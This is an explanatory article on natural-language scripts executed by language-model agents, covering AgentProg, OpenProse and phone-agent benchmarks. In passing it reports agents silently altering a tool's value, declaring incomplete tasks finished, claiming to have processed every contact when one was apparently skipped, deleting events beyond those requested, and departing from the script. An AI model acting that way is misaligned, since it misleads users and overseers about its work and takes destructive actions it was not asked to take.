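# Natural-language scripts for AI agents: how language models execute them and how they misread them

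## What a natural-language script is and what executes it

A natural-language script is a program written as English instructions and executed by a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It has named values and lines that can be grouped, repeated or skipped, as in ordinary code, but it does not spell out how to do each step. For example, "Get the user's name" is a complete line that states a goal and lets the model decide how to achieve it. A line like this is called a *fuzzy step*.

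People use such scripts to direct AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as opening apps, reading files and sending messages. In *AgentProg*, Tian, Wen and colleagues (2026) use such scripts to direct an agent that operates Android phones. Their notation, Semantic Task Program, lets a writer specify the procedure exactly ("iterate exactly 10 times") and leave the means vague ("extract the sentiment"). They argue that traditional code requires precision everywhere, while a free-form prompt gives the model no structure to follow.

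Even when an instruction in a natural-language script is clear to one colleague, another would often interpret it differently. A model that misinterprets a line can carry on and finish the run with a wrong result and no error message. Programmers call this a *silent error*.

### The expense script

A constructed example makes the parts visible. A company pays back its staff's expenses, and an agent works through the claims with this script:

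```
1  read table "claims.csv" as {claims}
2  set {total} to 0
3  iterate through each row in {claims} as {claim}:
4      if the amount is over 100 and there is no receipt or the claim is late:
5          ask the manager about {claim}
6      else:
7          approve {claim}
8          add the amount of {claim} to {total}
9  tell user "Approved total: {total}"
```

The table has five rows. The amounts are text, as they might be in a file from a spreadsheet, and one has a comma.

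| Claim | Amount | Receipt | Submitted | What the author wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "95" | yes | on time | approve |
| B | "100" | no | on time | approve |
| C | "1,200" | no | on time | ask the manager |
| D | "80" | yes | late | ask the manager |
| E | "N/A" | no | on time | report that it has no amount |

The author wants the agent to refer any claim over 100 that lacks a receipt, and any late claim, whatever its size, to the manager. B is approved because 100 is not over 100. C is referred because it has no receipt, and D because it is late. The author expects the agent to notice that there is nothing to add for E and to say so, though the script contains no instruction to do this. The approved total is 95 + 100 = 195.

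If a run ends on any total other than 195, something went wrong. A total of 195 probably means the run was correct, but the agent could have left D out of the sum and still forgotten to ask the manager.

### The words for its parts

A program is a set of instructions for a machine to carry out, and an *interpreter* is whatever reads the program and carries it out step by step. The interpreter for the programming language Python is itself software, and it applies the same fixed rules to a line every time. Those rules are the *semantics* of the language. The interpreter for the expense script is a language model, either alone or surrounded by ordinary code called the *host program*.

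A *variable* is a name for a value that can change during the run. The script marks its variables with braces, as in {total}, which starts at 0 and should reach 195. Every value has a *type*, such as number, text, or true-or-false, which determines what an operation does with it. Adding the numbers 95 and 100 gives 195, but joining the texts "95" and "100" gives "95100". The expense script doesn't declare that an amount is a number, so the model has to infer it from the word "amount" and from what the cell looks like.

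*Control flow* is the order in which lines run. *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) names three structures that an interpreter must handle to run arbitrary algorithms, citing a 1966 result by Böhm and Jacopini. They are sequence (one line after another), selection (a choice between branches) and iteration (a loop). The nine-line script uses all three. Lines 1 and 2 run in sequence, line 3 opens a loop over the claims, and line 4 chooses between two branches for each claim.

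Whoever executes the script also has to know where the loop ends, which the script shows by indentation, as Python does. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which statements are grouped together, according to the *Indentation* section of the Python documentation. *A Byte of Python*, a beginners' book, calls such a group a *block*. Lines 7 and 8 form one block and run only for approved claims. Line 9 is not indented, so it is outside the loop and runs once. Python enforces the convention strictly. In one of the book's examples, a single stray space before a line stops the program with an error.

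### How a language model can be an interpreter

Strictly speaking, a language model only takes a text, split into *tokens* (words or fragments of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Wu, Yang and Murali (2026) explain in *Imprompt* how this affects programs. A conventional machine executes a program's instructions in the appropriate order, but a language model generates text in response to them. An "if" or a "while" expresses the writer's intent, and the order of execution is guaranteed only if something other than the model enforces it.

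So the model needs help to act as an interpreter, and most of that help is supplying the right text at the right moment. *AIOS Compiler* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2024) presents CoRE, a system that assembles a new prompt for every step. The prompt contains a description of the whole task, a summary of progress so far, the current instruction and, where relevant, an *observation*, which is the result of an earlier tool call, such as search results. The model responds, calls a tool if the step needs one, and then determines the next step.

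For claim B at line 8, the model receives the script with line 8 marked as current, the value 95 for {total}, and B's row from the table. It should return 195 as the new value for {total}. When the run reaches line 5 with claim C, the model should return an action, a message to the manager, and leave {total} unchanged. At every step of every run, the model receives the script, the current values and an observation, and returns an action or a new value.

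Designers differ over how much of the bookkeeping to leave to the model. *Cognitive BASIC* (2025) leaves all of it to the model. Its interpreter is an English description that instructs the model to execute the numbered lines in ascending order, jump where a line requires it, update a small memory after each line, and print a log entry. These rules are as definite as those of BASIC, the old teaching language the system is named after, but whether a run follows them depends on the same model that is doing the work.

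The computer scientist Erik Meijer, in his 2024 essay *Virtual Machinations*, instead hides the values from the model to keep it from altering them. In his example, a weather tool returns a temperature of 10000°F, and the model, judging this too high, tells the user 100°F. To prevent this, a program outside the model stores each value, and the model handles only names such as @weatherInCity. In the expense script, this would stop the model from changing {total}. But the model could no longer see whether an amount is over 100, so the host program would have to make the comparison or show the model the figure.

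A host program also needs answers in a form it can use, such as a number or a yes or no. *Constrained decoding* guarantees the required format. Before each token, software blocks every continuation that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that this cannot lower expected accuracy if the prompt, format and reasoning stay the same and the correct answer fits the constraint. If the correct answer is "N/A", a constraint that allows only digits forces the model to invent a number (Claim E).

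Correct form does not show that an answer is correct, either. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test on function calls, the structured requests a model uses to call a tool. For the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already well formed, the constraint did not change accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of well-formed calls by 15.5 percentage points and accuracy by 5.5.

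### Four things that look alike

The words "if the claim is late, ask the manager" could appear in four kinds of text, which differ in what reads the words and when.

An ordinary prompt makes a request, and the model decides how to go through the claims and what to keep track of. There is no current line to point to and no {total} to inspect. But the boundary between a prompt and a script is blurry. Zheng and colleagues show a prompt of a few lines that asks for five sentences, each built around a keyword from the sentence before. The model keeps track of both the count and the keyword, so this short prompt already contains a loop with a variable.

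Each instruction in a natural-language script has a fixed place, and the model interprets it again every time the run reaches it. If the script processes five claims, the model interprets the same instruction five times. This allows the script to handle a claim marked "missed the deadline" when the others are marked "late", but it also means the model can treat two identical claims differently.

A third possibility is to have the model translate the English into code once, before any claim comes in. An ordinary interpreter then runs the code without the model. If the translation is wrong, it is wrong in the same way for every claim, and a programmer can find the mistake in the code.

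The last kind only resembles English. HyperTalk, the language of Apple's HyperCard software, has keywords that a beginner can read at sight, but its grammar is as rigid as that of any other programming language. The Electronic Labyrinth's *HyperTalk versus English* gives the example "if the door is open then close it", which HyperTalk rejects with the message "Can't understand arguments to close." Asking for "the mark" of a card also fails, because HyperTalk accepts only "marked". These errors are annoying, and they confuse people because the rest of the language reads so much like English, but they make the failure obvious. A language model would accept both instructions and act on its best guess.

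Working systems mix these kinds. In *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026), the steps of a plan are in free English, but the platform looks for reserved words such as IF, GOTO and FORALL and manages the jumps and repetitions itself. A language model still decides whether the condition after an IF holds. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) goes further by putting the whole workflow in ordinary code, which calls the model only at steps that need reasoning or generation. *Unleashing the Power of End-User Programmable AI* (Meijer, 2025) presents Universalis, a near-English language for experts to read and machines to write. Language models execute it, but its data queries become code in Kotlin, a conventional programming language. "Programming in English" can describe any of these systems, so readers can't tell much from the label about where a misreading could enter.

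### A short history

People wanted to program computers in English long before language models existed. According to University of Washington course notes, COBOL, which dates from around 1960, resembled English so that managers could read it. In 1966 Jean Sammet made a "personal plea", in *The use of English as a programming language*, for programming in English or any other natural language. Thompson (1966), in *English for the computer*, thought that few would question the goal but that everyone seriously doubted it was feasible. Edsger Dijkstra later objected to the goal itself. HyperTalk, which accepted statements such as `put zero into counter`, brought English-like code to a mass public because HyperCard came free with every Macintosh from 1987 through 1998, as the computing educator Mark Guzdial recalls. Researchers also built systems that translated certain English instructions into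 Python or file-handling commands, several of which Xu and colleagues list. Direct execution of English had to wait for language models. After preliminary studies in 2023, by Jojic and colleagues among others, Zheng and colleagues wrote 30 textbook algorithms in English and ran 300 instances of them on models of that period. GPT-4 executed them effectively as long as the arithmetic stayed light. On a separate test of whether brackets in a sequence match, GPT-4 got every case right, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo got 66 percent right, where guessing would give 50 percent. Those models are now old, and the idea has since become a product. OpenProse is a framework for running programs in structured English with an agent such as Claude Code. Its builder, Dan Barrett, said that "People were shocked that it works" in *Genie Lessons from Genie Sessions*, a recording with the programmer Kent Beck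 that OpenProse sponsored.

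## Writing the script: statements, variables and indented blocks

The expense script follows the notation of Semantic Task Program, the language Tian and colleagues designed for their phone agent. They describe it in a short appendix, mostly through examples. In their system, a language model drafts the script from a user's request, so a person may only have to read and correct it, which takes much the same knowledge as writing one.

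### Statements

A statement is an instruction on a line of its own. It has to make the goal clear, but the wording is free. Line 5 of the expense script, "ask the manager about {claim}", could be any of these:

```
send {claim} to the manager for a decision
check with the manager whether to pay {claim}
get the manager's verdict on {claim}
```

These lines aren't equivalent, because an agent could consider "send" done as soon as the message is out, while "get the verdict" suggests waiting for an answer. Similarly, the appendix gives four valid ways to greet the user. Three of them contain the text "Hello, world!", but the other, `send a greeting message to user`, lets the model pick the words. That is fine if a person reads the message, but not if a program searches for the exact text.

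Commands for files, browsers and other tools take the same form. The line `save {total} to file "july.txt"` specifies the result, and the agent works out how to produce it. If a line mentions "the Search button", the agent looks for one on the open page. Writers can also use a little Python, such as `print("Done")`, which the agent treats as a request to show the text. Anything after a # is a comment for human readers.

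### Variables and types

A variable comes into being when a line first assigns something to it. Several verbs will do:

```
set {limit} to 100
store today's date into {today}
count the late claims, record as {lateCount}
```

When a later line contains {limit}, the agent substitutes the current value. The braces help the model distinguish a stored value from an ordinary word. The expense script doesn't use them consistently. Line 4 tests "the amount" without braces, so the model has to infer that this means the amount in {claim}.

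The appendix names six types of value.

| Type | What it holds | Example from the expense claims |
|---|---|---|
| Text | characters | "1,200", the amount of claim C |
| Number | a quantity | 195, the final {total} |
| Boolean | true or false | whether claim A has a receipt |
| List | values in order | the amounts of all five claims |
| Object | named properties | one row, with its amount and receipt |
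| Table | a list of objects | {claims} |

To refer to a property of an object, a writer can use a dot, as in {claim.amount}, or a possessive, as in {claim's amount}.

Tian and colleagues think that letting the agent infer these types suits both novice programmers and language models, since both may struggle with strict typing. A writer who wants to be sure of a type can add a hint, such as `convert {answer} to number`. When a value has the wrong type for an operation, the agent tries a reasonable conversion or reports the problem in plain language.

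### Conditions, loops and functions

A line that opens a block ends with a colon. A condition can use an operator, as in `if {amount} > 100`, or plain words, as in `if the claim looks like a duplicate`. Further cases follow under `else, if` and `else`. There are three kinds of loop:

```
repeat 3 times:
    tell user "Reminder {loop.iteration} of 3"

iterate through each item in {lateClaims} as {late}:
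    ask the manager about {late}

while {inbox} has unread messages:
    read the next message
```

A `repeat` loop runs a fixed number of times, and {loop.iteration} holds the number of the current pass, counting from 1. An `iterate` loop goes through a collection, and a `while` loop continues as long as its condition is true.

A function gives a group of lines a name, so that a script can use them in several places:

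```
define function named "budget left":
    function inputs: {budget} (number), {spent} (number)
    calculate {budget} - {spent}, record as {left}
    function returns {left}

execute function "budget left", with {budget} as 500 and {spent} as {total}, save result as {remaining}
```

With {total} at 195, {remaining} should be 305. The word "number" in parentheses is a type hint.

### A rigid skeleton with soft instructions

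Tian and colleagues describe their design as a "rigid skeleton" of loops, conditions and functions, with "soft" instructions inside it. They chose it because a script that names exact buttons and commands fails when a phone app changes its layout or when the agent has no documentation for an app. An instruction like "add a new contact" still makes sense on a new screen, and the skeleton keeps the overall task in order while the agent works out the details.

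Their results fit this argument, but the notation can explain only part of the difference in scores between the two agents. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in Android apps, AgentProg completed 78 percent of the tasks, while AutoDroid-V2, an earlier agent that writes exact scripts, completed 26 percent. But AutoDroid-V2 was designed for small language models, while AgentProg ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. AgentProg also keeps a running list describing the phone's likely state, and without that list its score fell to 53.9 percent.

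The skeleton is also less rigid than the name suggests. The appendix gives no rule for many situations that a conventional language would settle.

| Left undefined | Where it comes up | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (where a variable exists) | {claim} after the loop, or {left} after the function returns | keeps its last value, or disappears |
| Ends of a range | "between 18 and 65" | 65 counts, or it doesn't |
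| Precedence (which operator applies first) | "and" with "or" in line 4 | group the "and" first, or the "or" |
| Failed conversion | "N/A" as a number | stop, skip the value, or substitute one |
| Unknown names | {totl} typed for {total} | a new variable, or a typo to repair |
| Changes outside the script | a `while` loop that tests a stored value | use the stored value, or look again |
| Waiting | "ask the manager" | wait for the reply, or carry on |
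| Leaving a block early | "skip to the next claim" | a jump, or one more soft instruction |

One of the appendix's examples depends on such a gap. A `while` loop runs as long as {systemStatus} is "active", but the two lines in its body only check for new messages and wait ten seconds. Neither line updates {systemStatus}, so as ordinary code the loop would never end once it started. It can end only if the model treats the condition as a reason to check the system again.

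Most of the gaps are in the skeleton, where the case for soft instructions doesn't apply. An app's changing layout is a good reason to leave "add a new contact" vague, but not to leave open whether a range includes its ends. A page of rules would settle most of the questions in the table, though people would have to learn the rules and the model would have to follow them. Without such rules, the writer can settle a point in the script itself, for instance by writing "from 18 to 65, including both".

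### OpenProse in early 2026

OpenProse began with many more rules. Its early README explained the aim in terms close to those of Tian and colleagues: OpenProse offered structure for control flow and natural language for conditions. Programs were files ending in .prose, and most of the work in them went to *sessions*. A session is a separate run of a model that receives a prompt, does one task and hands back a result. In this syntax the expense script might look like this:

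```
input claims: "The expense claims, one per row"
let total = "0"

for claim in claims:
  if **the amount is over 100 and there is no receipt or the claim is late**:
    session "Ask the manager about this claim"
      context: claim
  else:
    total = session "Approve this claim and return the total plus its amount"
      context: [claim, total]

output approved = total
```

Indentation works as in Python. The word `let` creates a variable that later lines may change, and `const` creates one that they may not change. The word `context` lists the values a session receives. Double asterisks mark a condition that the model must judge by its meaning.

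The grammar in OpenProse's published language reference accepts only conditions marked with asterisks in an `if`, so a plain comparison like "over 100" gets the same marks as "the claim looks suspicious". The grammar also has no arithmetic or numeric values, so {total} starts as the text "0" in the example and a session has to do each addition.

The reference lists 28 numbered errors that block a run and 11 warnings that don't, and further checks appear beside each construct. These are some of them:

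| What the writer did | Result |
|---|---|
| left out a closing quotation mark | error |
| gave two variables the same name | error |
| used a name in braces that no line defines | error |
| left a marked condition empty | error |
| wrote a very short condition | warning that it may be ambiguous |
| wrote an open-ended loop with no condition and no limit | warning |

A misspelled {totl} is therefore an error in OpenProse, whereas Semantic Task Program has no rule for it. But the checker is a language model too. The agent reads the reference, which contains instructions to parse the program, validate it and report problems by line and column. It may miss a mistake, such as a duplicate name, or fix one without comment. In a guest post for the newsletter Turing Post, supported by OpenProse and written about a later version, Weitekamp tells beginners not to worry much about exact syntax because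 the agent can correct it. This makes the language easier to start with, but a run without errors is weak evidence that the program has no mistakes.

More rules also created more chances for contradictions in OpenProse. One passage of the reference requires every variable name to be unique, because the system stores each value in a file named after its variable. Other passages let a loop variable reuse the name of an outer variable with only a warning. For loops that run until a condition holds, one passage requires the model to check the condition after each pass, and another requires it to check before the first. If the condition already holds at the start, the body runs once under the first rule and not at all under the second. A conventional interpreter would behave the same way every time because its code implements one of the rules, but a model that reads both passages can follow either.

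To run a program, the agent reads a second document, which opens with the statement "You are the OpenProse VM". A VM, or virtual machine, is a computer that exists only as software. As of February 2026, the document instructs the agent to follow the program's structure strictly, but lets it judge the marked conditions, decide whether a session has finished, and choose how to adapt one session's result for the next. OpenProse argues that a language model will simulate a machine if it reads a detailed enough description of one, and that a simulation that launches real sessions and writes real files is no different from the machine itself.

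The argument shows that the effects are real, but not that they are the ones the script specifies. An agent that skips a line still launches real sessions and writes real files.

### From steps to contracts

By May 2026 the project had moved to Markdown, the plain-text format in which # signs mark headings. The default kind of program now declares results and leaves the steps to the agent. OpenProse calls such a file a contract. For the expense claims, one could read:

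```
---
name: expense-claims
kind: service
---

### Requires

- `claims`: a table with the amount, receipt and lateness of each claim

### Ensures

- `referred`: every late claim, and every claim over 100 without a receipt,
  sent to the manager
- `unreadable`: every other claim whose amount is not a number
- `total`: the sum of all remaining claims, each of them approved

### Strategies

- when an amount is not a number: report the claim and do not guess
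```

"Requires" lists what must be in place before the program starts, and "Ensures" lists what the program must deliver. Beck compares "Ensures" to a *postcondition*, a condition that must hold once a piece of code has finished. The contract has no loop and no current line. When a program has several components, a part of the system called Forme connects them by matching one component's "Ensures" to another's "Requires". If the exact order matters, the writer can add an "Execution" section in ProseScript, a step-by-step notation that looks much like the old syntax.

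The project's website, OpenProse's *Author Outcomes*, gives three reasons for preferring Markdown to a custom syntax. The first is that "Human understanding is the bottleneck", and teams already write and review Markdown. The others are that a custom syntax needs a parser and that it "fights the model's training". The first reason is convincing, since a manager could check the contract above without learning a language. The other two are weaker, because the early reference made the agent itself the parser and the early syntax resembled Python, which is common in models' training data. The website does not compare how often models misread each form. Barrett gave a broader motive in the interview with Beck. He thinks the whole industry is moving toward declaring outcomes and letting agents work out how to reach them.

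An advantage of using a contract for the expense claims is that the author has to describe the finished state and so decide what should happen to claim E, which the nine-line script doesn't cover. But Gonsalvez points out in *OpenProse* that written-out steps are easier to debug because their order is in the code, whereas with contracts a person has to understand how the system arrived at its order. If claim D ends up in the total, someone debugging the nine-line script at least has a specific line to check.

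The promises in an OpenProse contract are written in English, so they can be ambiguous. The contract above doesn't define "late", for example. OpenProse acknowledges that its language isn't deterministic, but calling it unambiguous is too strong. Weitekamp is more careful, warning that a contract contains only the judgement its author put into it, so a bad one will "faithfully and repeatably do the wrong thing". He also warns that only the best models run these programs well.

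AIWG's *prose-integration Overview*, the notes for a third-party add-on, explains that the model treats "ensures" as an obligation and not as a description. A promise in a script therefore depends heavily on how the model interprets that one word. In November 2026 OpenProse described a separate check, in which an agent does the work and an evaluator assesses whether the result meets the contract's requirements.

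OpenProse had changed its headings again by July 2026. It used "Maintains" in place of "Ensures" for goals that must stay true over time, and "Parameters" and "Returns" for functions that run once. It treated .prose files only as material to upgrade. Anyone who copies an example should therefore check which version it belongs to.

### What to decide at each line

Writers face some of the same decisions at almost every line, whichever notation they pick. A drafting tool can help find these decisions. OpenProse's `prose write` command turns rough English into a program and asks the user a few questions along the way. If nobody is there to answer, OpenProse has the agent return the missing decisions instead of guessing.

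The writer first has to decide which values to name. AgentProg drops old parts of the history as a run goes on but keeps declared variables, so a phone number from fifty steps ago is still available. Some of the other agents that Tian and colleagues tested opened a to-do note, failed to retain all its items and then carried out later tasks with wrong details. A person can also inspect a named value. But every name has to be kept unique and up to date, in languages whose scope rules are missing or contradictory. A value that only the next line uses usually doesn't need a name. The amount of a claim should have one, because lines 4 and 8 both use it, and the model could otherwise read "1,200" one way in the comparison and another way in the sum.

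A type hint is worth adding where a wrong type would change the result. It costs one line, but it covers only the case where the conversion works, so the writer should add what to do when it doesn't:

```
convert the amount of {claim} to a number, record as {amount}
if the conversion fails:
    tell user "{claim} has no usable amount"
else:
    ...
```

The rest of the loop's body goes under `else` so that the run cannot approve claim E. This would also keep a late claim with an unreadable amount from reaching the manager, so a careful author would test for lateness first. A hint adds nothing for free text, such as the manager's reply.

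It also helps to show which conditions need judgement. Semantic Task Program has no marks for this, but a writer can instead use operators for plain comparisons and words for everything else. A reviewer can then see where two runs are most likely to differ, and a programmer can see which tests ordinary code could handle. Marking every condition, as early OpenProse required in an `if`, removes this benefit. Some conditions can be written either way. In the expense table, "late" is a value in a column, so `{claim.submitted} is "late"` needs no judgement. But that test would not match a row marked "missed the deadline", so "the claim is late" works better where the wording varies.

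## Running the script: how a model carries out each line and picks the next

To run a script, an agent must carry out the current line and then work out which line comes next. AgentProg, the phone agent from Tian and colleagues, uses a language model for both jobs, in separate calls. Their appendix has a step-by-step example in which a user gives the agent the names and numbers of Hana Ferreira, Sophie Martin and Olivia Alves, and asks it to add them as contacts and then text each of them a greeting that includes their name.

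### From request to script

First, the model turns the request into a script. The model's prompt contains a manual for the language, with worked examples and some rules. Each line that uses an app must name the app. The script must also remind the agent to save its work and take today's date from the phone, because the test phone's clock differs from the real time.

In shortened form, the script for the three contacts is:

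```
1  create list {contacts} with each person's name and number
2  iterate through each item in {contacts} as {contact}:
3      in the Contacts app, add {contact} and save
4      in Simple SMS Messenger, text "hello, {contact.name}" to {contact.number}
```

The user mentioned the contacts first and the messages second, but the model has chosen a loop that adds and texts one person before moving to the next. If every pass succeeds, the result is the same as adding all the contacts first. If the run stops halfway, some people will have both a contact entry and a message, and the others will have neither.

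### Two calls for each step

AgentProg then alternates between two kinds of model call. In *action generation*, the model writes a few lines of Python for the current line of the script, and AgentProg runs them on the phone. In *program counter update*, the model uses the outcome to set the program counter, which marks the current line.

At line 3, the prompt for action generation contains the following:

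| Part of the prompt | Content at this step |
|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | how to write the Python, which phone commands exist, how to update the beliefs |
| Script | the full text, with an arrow at line 3 |
| Current line | line 3 again, on its own |
| Code history | the Python that started the loop and fetched a person from the list |
| Variables | the three people in {contacts}, Sophie Martin as {contact}, the latest screenshot |
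| Beliefs | the phone shows its home screen, the loop has started, the next step is to open Contacts |

The model returns `mobile.start_app(app_name="Contacts")` and a new list of beliefs. It doesn't write the rest of the steps for adding Sophie yet, because the instructions recommend one screen operation at a time. To press a button, the code passes a description such as "'+' button" to a second model, UI-TARS-1.5, which finds the button on the screen. The Python code can also call a language model, for instance to tidy up irregular data.

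In the second call, the model can *hold* (stay on the line), *continue* (go to the next one), *break* (leave the loop) or *return* (leave the function). The app is open but Sophie isn't in it yet, so the model picks *hold*. Line 3 therefore takes several rounds of code before the model can pick *continue*.

The Python code contains no loops. At line 2 the model writes code that fetches one person, and each later visit to line 2 fetches the next. After the last person, Python raises a StopIteration error, and the model responds with break. Python therefore detects the end of the list, but the model still has to react correctly.

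Conditions work in a similar way. The instructions forbid `if` in the Python, so the code only computes whether the condition is true. For line 4 of the expense script, it might be:

```
judge = (amount > 100 and not has_receipt) or is_late
```

For claim B the result is false, so the model should pick break, which at a condition leads to the `else` branch. The walkthrough uses break for both conditions and loops, but the general instructions to the model explain only its use in loops. Python evaluates this expression reliably, but the model can still misplace the parentheses when it writes the code, or choose the wrong branch after seeing a correct result.

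A wrong move can also corrupt the result of a line that ran correctly. Suppose line 8 has just added claim B's 100 to {total}, but the model treats the addition as still to be done. It picks hold, so the line runs again and adds the 100 a second time, making the final total 295.

The walkthrough may itself skip a step. In the prompts that Tian and colleagues print, the agent is working on Sophie, the second person on the list, and its beliefs describe a Contacts app with no contacts, although Hana should already be there. At the end, its beliefs mention contact entries and messages for Sophie and Olivia but not Hana, yet the agent concludes that it has processed everyone. The example may have been edited, or the model may have misread the screen. But a run that skipped Hana would look the same, and its loop would also end normally, so someone checking the run would have to open the Contacts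 app to find out.

### What the model gets to remember

A long run produces far more history than the model needs, so AgentProg uses the script's structure to decide what to leave out of the prompt. It stores the run as an *execution tree*, attaching each executed line below the previous one. For a condition, the tree contains only the branch that the run took, and each pass through a loop starts a separate branch. The prompt includes only the path from the start of the tree to the current line.

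When the expense script reaches line 8 for claim B, this path contains lines 1 and 2, the start of the loop and the steps so far for B. The steps for claim A are on another branch, so the model no longer receives them. A's amount is still available because line 8 added it to {total}, which is now 95. But the script never stores which claims the agent has approved. If the author later added a line asking for a list of them, the model would have to rely on whatever approvals its beliefs happened to include. The author should therefore use a variable to store anything that a later line needs from a finished pass.

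When a line runs again, AgentProg does retrieve earlier runs of that line from the finished passes and shows the model what it did and what changed. At line 5, before contacting the manager about claim D, the model could see how it did so for claim C. Tian and colleagues expect this to make repeated work more consistent. It could also lead the model to repeat a mistake, and their tests don't isolate the effect of showing earlier runs.

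### Checking beliefs against the screen

Variables hold the script's data, and the list of beliefs records the state of the phone, such as which app is open and what is on the clipboard. The agent needs this list because a screenshot shows only some of that state. In both kinds of call, the model first describes the screenshot and then compares it with the list. It corrects or removes any belief that the screen contradicts and keeps any that the screen can neither confirm nor refute, since the list may be the only record of that information.

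In an example from Tian and colleagues, an app suddenly closes while an agent is filling in a contact form. The list shows the name and email fields as filled, but the screenshot shows the home screen. The model marks the form as lost, reopens the app and starts again. Without the list, an agent might assume the step had worked and look for a Save button that is no longer there.

The agent can also use its beliefs to correct a bad script. For a maze task, the model generated a script that didn't account for obstacles: go down as far as possible, then right. When a move to the right had no effect, the agent recorded a blocked cell, switched to alternating between the two directions and reached the goal.

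The agent succeeded in the maze by departing from the script, which its instructions allow. If the model's plan for the next action conflicts with the current line, the plan takes priority. This makes sense on a phone where apps crash, but it weakens the script as a set of rules. A model that considered claim D too small to bother the manager with could plan to approve it, and the total would be 275.

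The check can also miss errors, because the same model forms the beliefs and tests them against the screen. If it misreads an amount and then displays the wrong total, the screen matches its beliefs, so the check passes.

### Test results

Tian and colleagues tested AgentProg on the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld and on AW-Extend, a set of 19 longer tasks they built from AndroidWorld. Both run on an emulated phone, and a program checks the phone's state to decide whether the agent succeeded. The AW-Extend tasks take more than 30 steps on average. Some combine different jobs, such as reading a to-do note and doing everything on it, while others repeat one job, such as entering an expense, ten or twenty times.

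The other agents manage their history in different ways. M3A writes a summary after each step, Mobile-Agent-v3 keeps a list of subtasks and revises it, and UI-TARS keeps the five latest screenshots along with a text history.

| Agent | Main model | AndroidWorld (%) | AW-Extend (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.7 | 28.9 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | GUI-Owl-32B | 73.3 | 28.9 |
| UI-TARS | UI-TARS-1.5 | 64.2 | 36.8 |
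| AgentProg | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0 | 68.4 |
| AgentProg without declared variables | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.2 | 50.0 |
| AgentProg without the execution tree | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6 | 39.5 |
| AgentProg without the beliefs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.9 | 35.1 |

An agent can fail without detecting the error. In the to-do task, Mobile-Agent-v3 completed two of the three items in the note, then treated the task as complete and stopped. On the tasks that combine different jobs, it averaged only 34 steps per attempt, against 105 for AgentProg, because it often lost track of subtasks and stopped early. In another test, an agent that had to delete the events on the coming Saturday misinterpreted the phone's date and deleted Saturday events in other weeks as well.

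The last three rows of the table are the best evidence that AgentProg's parts matter, because the main model stays the same. Removing declared variables lowers performance the least, probably because the model can still create variables in its Python. Removing the beliefs lowers it the most, leaving AgentProg slightly below UI-TARS on the long tasks and well below Mobile-Agent-v3 on AndroidWorld. So the script alone, even with its tree and variables, does not account for AgentProg's lead, and the agent also needs a way to detect when the phone isn't in the state it expected.

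The comparison with other agents is weaker evidence because part of the gap may come from the agents' models. Of the three other agents, only M3A ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AgentProg also used UI-TARS-1.5 to find buttons. Mobile-Agent-v3 depends on a model trained specially for it, so Tian and colleagues could not simply replace that model with Gemini.

AW-Extend is also small, with only 19 tasks. AgentProg completed 13 of them (68.4 percent) and UI-TARS completed 7 (36.8 percent). If two equally good agents each attempted 19 independent tasks and completed 20 in total, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in ten. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more conclusive, but the totals don't show which tasks each agent completed.

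The tasks are also not very varied. Thirteen of the 19 involve adding or deleting many entries in a calendar, an expense app or a recipe app. Nine of those thirteen are deletions, for which the manual recommends a single line with no loop. If the generated scripts followed that advice, all the repetition happened inside one fuzzy step, where the tree has no loop passes to drop. The results therefore can't show how much a loop in the script helps with long work in general.

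### What a run costs

Tian and colleagues also measured the cost on AW-Extend tasks that AgentProg, Mobile-Agent-v3 and UI-TARS all completed.

| Average per task | AgentProg | Mobile-Agent-v3 | UI-TARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44 minutes | 27 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Output tokens | 179,700 | 22,100 | 3,200 |
| Changing part of the prompts, in tokens | 301,300 | 809,400 | 315,500 |
| Fixed part of the prompts, in tokens | 1,026,400 | 7,900 | 8,100 |

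Dropping old history kept the changing part of AgentProg's prompt near 9,000 tokens per step over 50 steps, while Mobile-Agent-v3 needed about 17,000 and UI-TARS's prompt kept growing. AgentProg also sends 12,500 tokens of fixed instructions with every call, but these are cheaper than their number suggests because a provider can store and reuse them. The output is a bigger problem because the model keeps rewriting its beliefs and needs a separate call to move the counter.

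Tian and colleagues argue that people care more about accuracy than speed when a long task runs in the background. They also suggest merging the two calls where possible.

Calling the model less often during loops also saves time. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent whose model plans a simple loop once, including what to do with each item and when to stop. A host program then repeats the action without calling the model for each item. The program counts an item only if it detects that the item changed, and it rejects a claim to have handled every item if the loop never reached the end of the list. Three of four loop tasks ran 2.8 to 5.4 times faster and used a sixth to a ninth of the tokens. The method suits identical actions, such as pressing the same button in each row. It wouldn't be enough for the expense claims, which each need a decision, but a similar count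 by the host program would show whether all five had been handled.

### AndroidWorld since then

AgentProg's score of 78.0 percent dates from December 2025, though the paper appeared at a conference in June 2026. The score was far higher than the 30.6 percent that *AndroidWorld* (2024) reported for the benchmark's first agent, and close to the human score of 80 percent.

AgentProg's score wasn't the highest even then, because scores above 90 percent had already been reported for three other agents in October 2025. In February 2026, *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reported that a system of cooperating agents had completed all 116 tasks. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reported 82.6 percent in July, and Ying and colleagues reported an average of 86.5 percent over three trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash in November.

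Small differences between such scores mean little. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran six models four times each under identical settings, and one model's scores ranged from 51.7 to 56.9 percent. The agent FinalRun scored 71.6 percent in that paper's test and about 59 percent in the test by Ying and colleagues, which used a different Gemini model. AgentProg's 4.7-point lead over Mobile-Agent-v3 is too small to show which is better.

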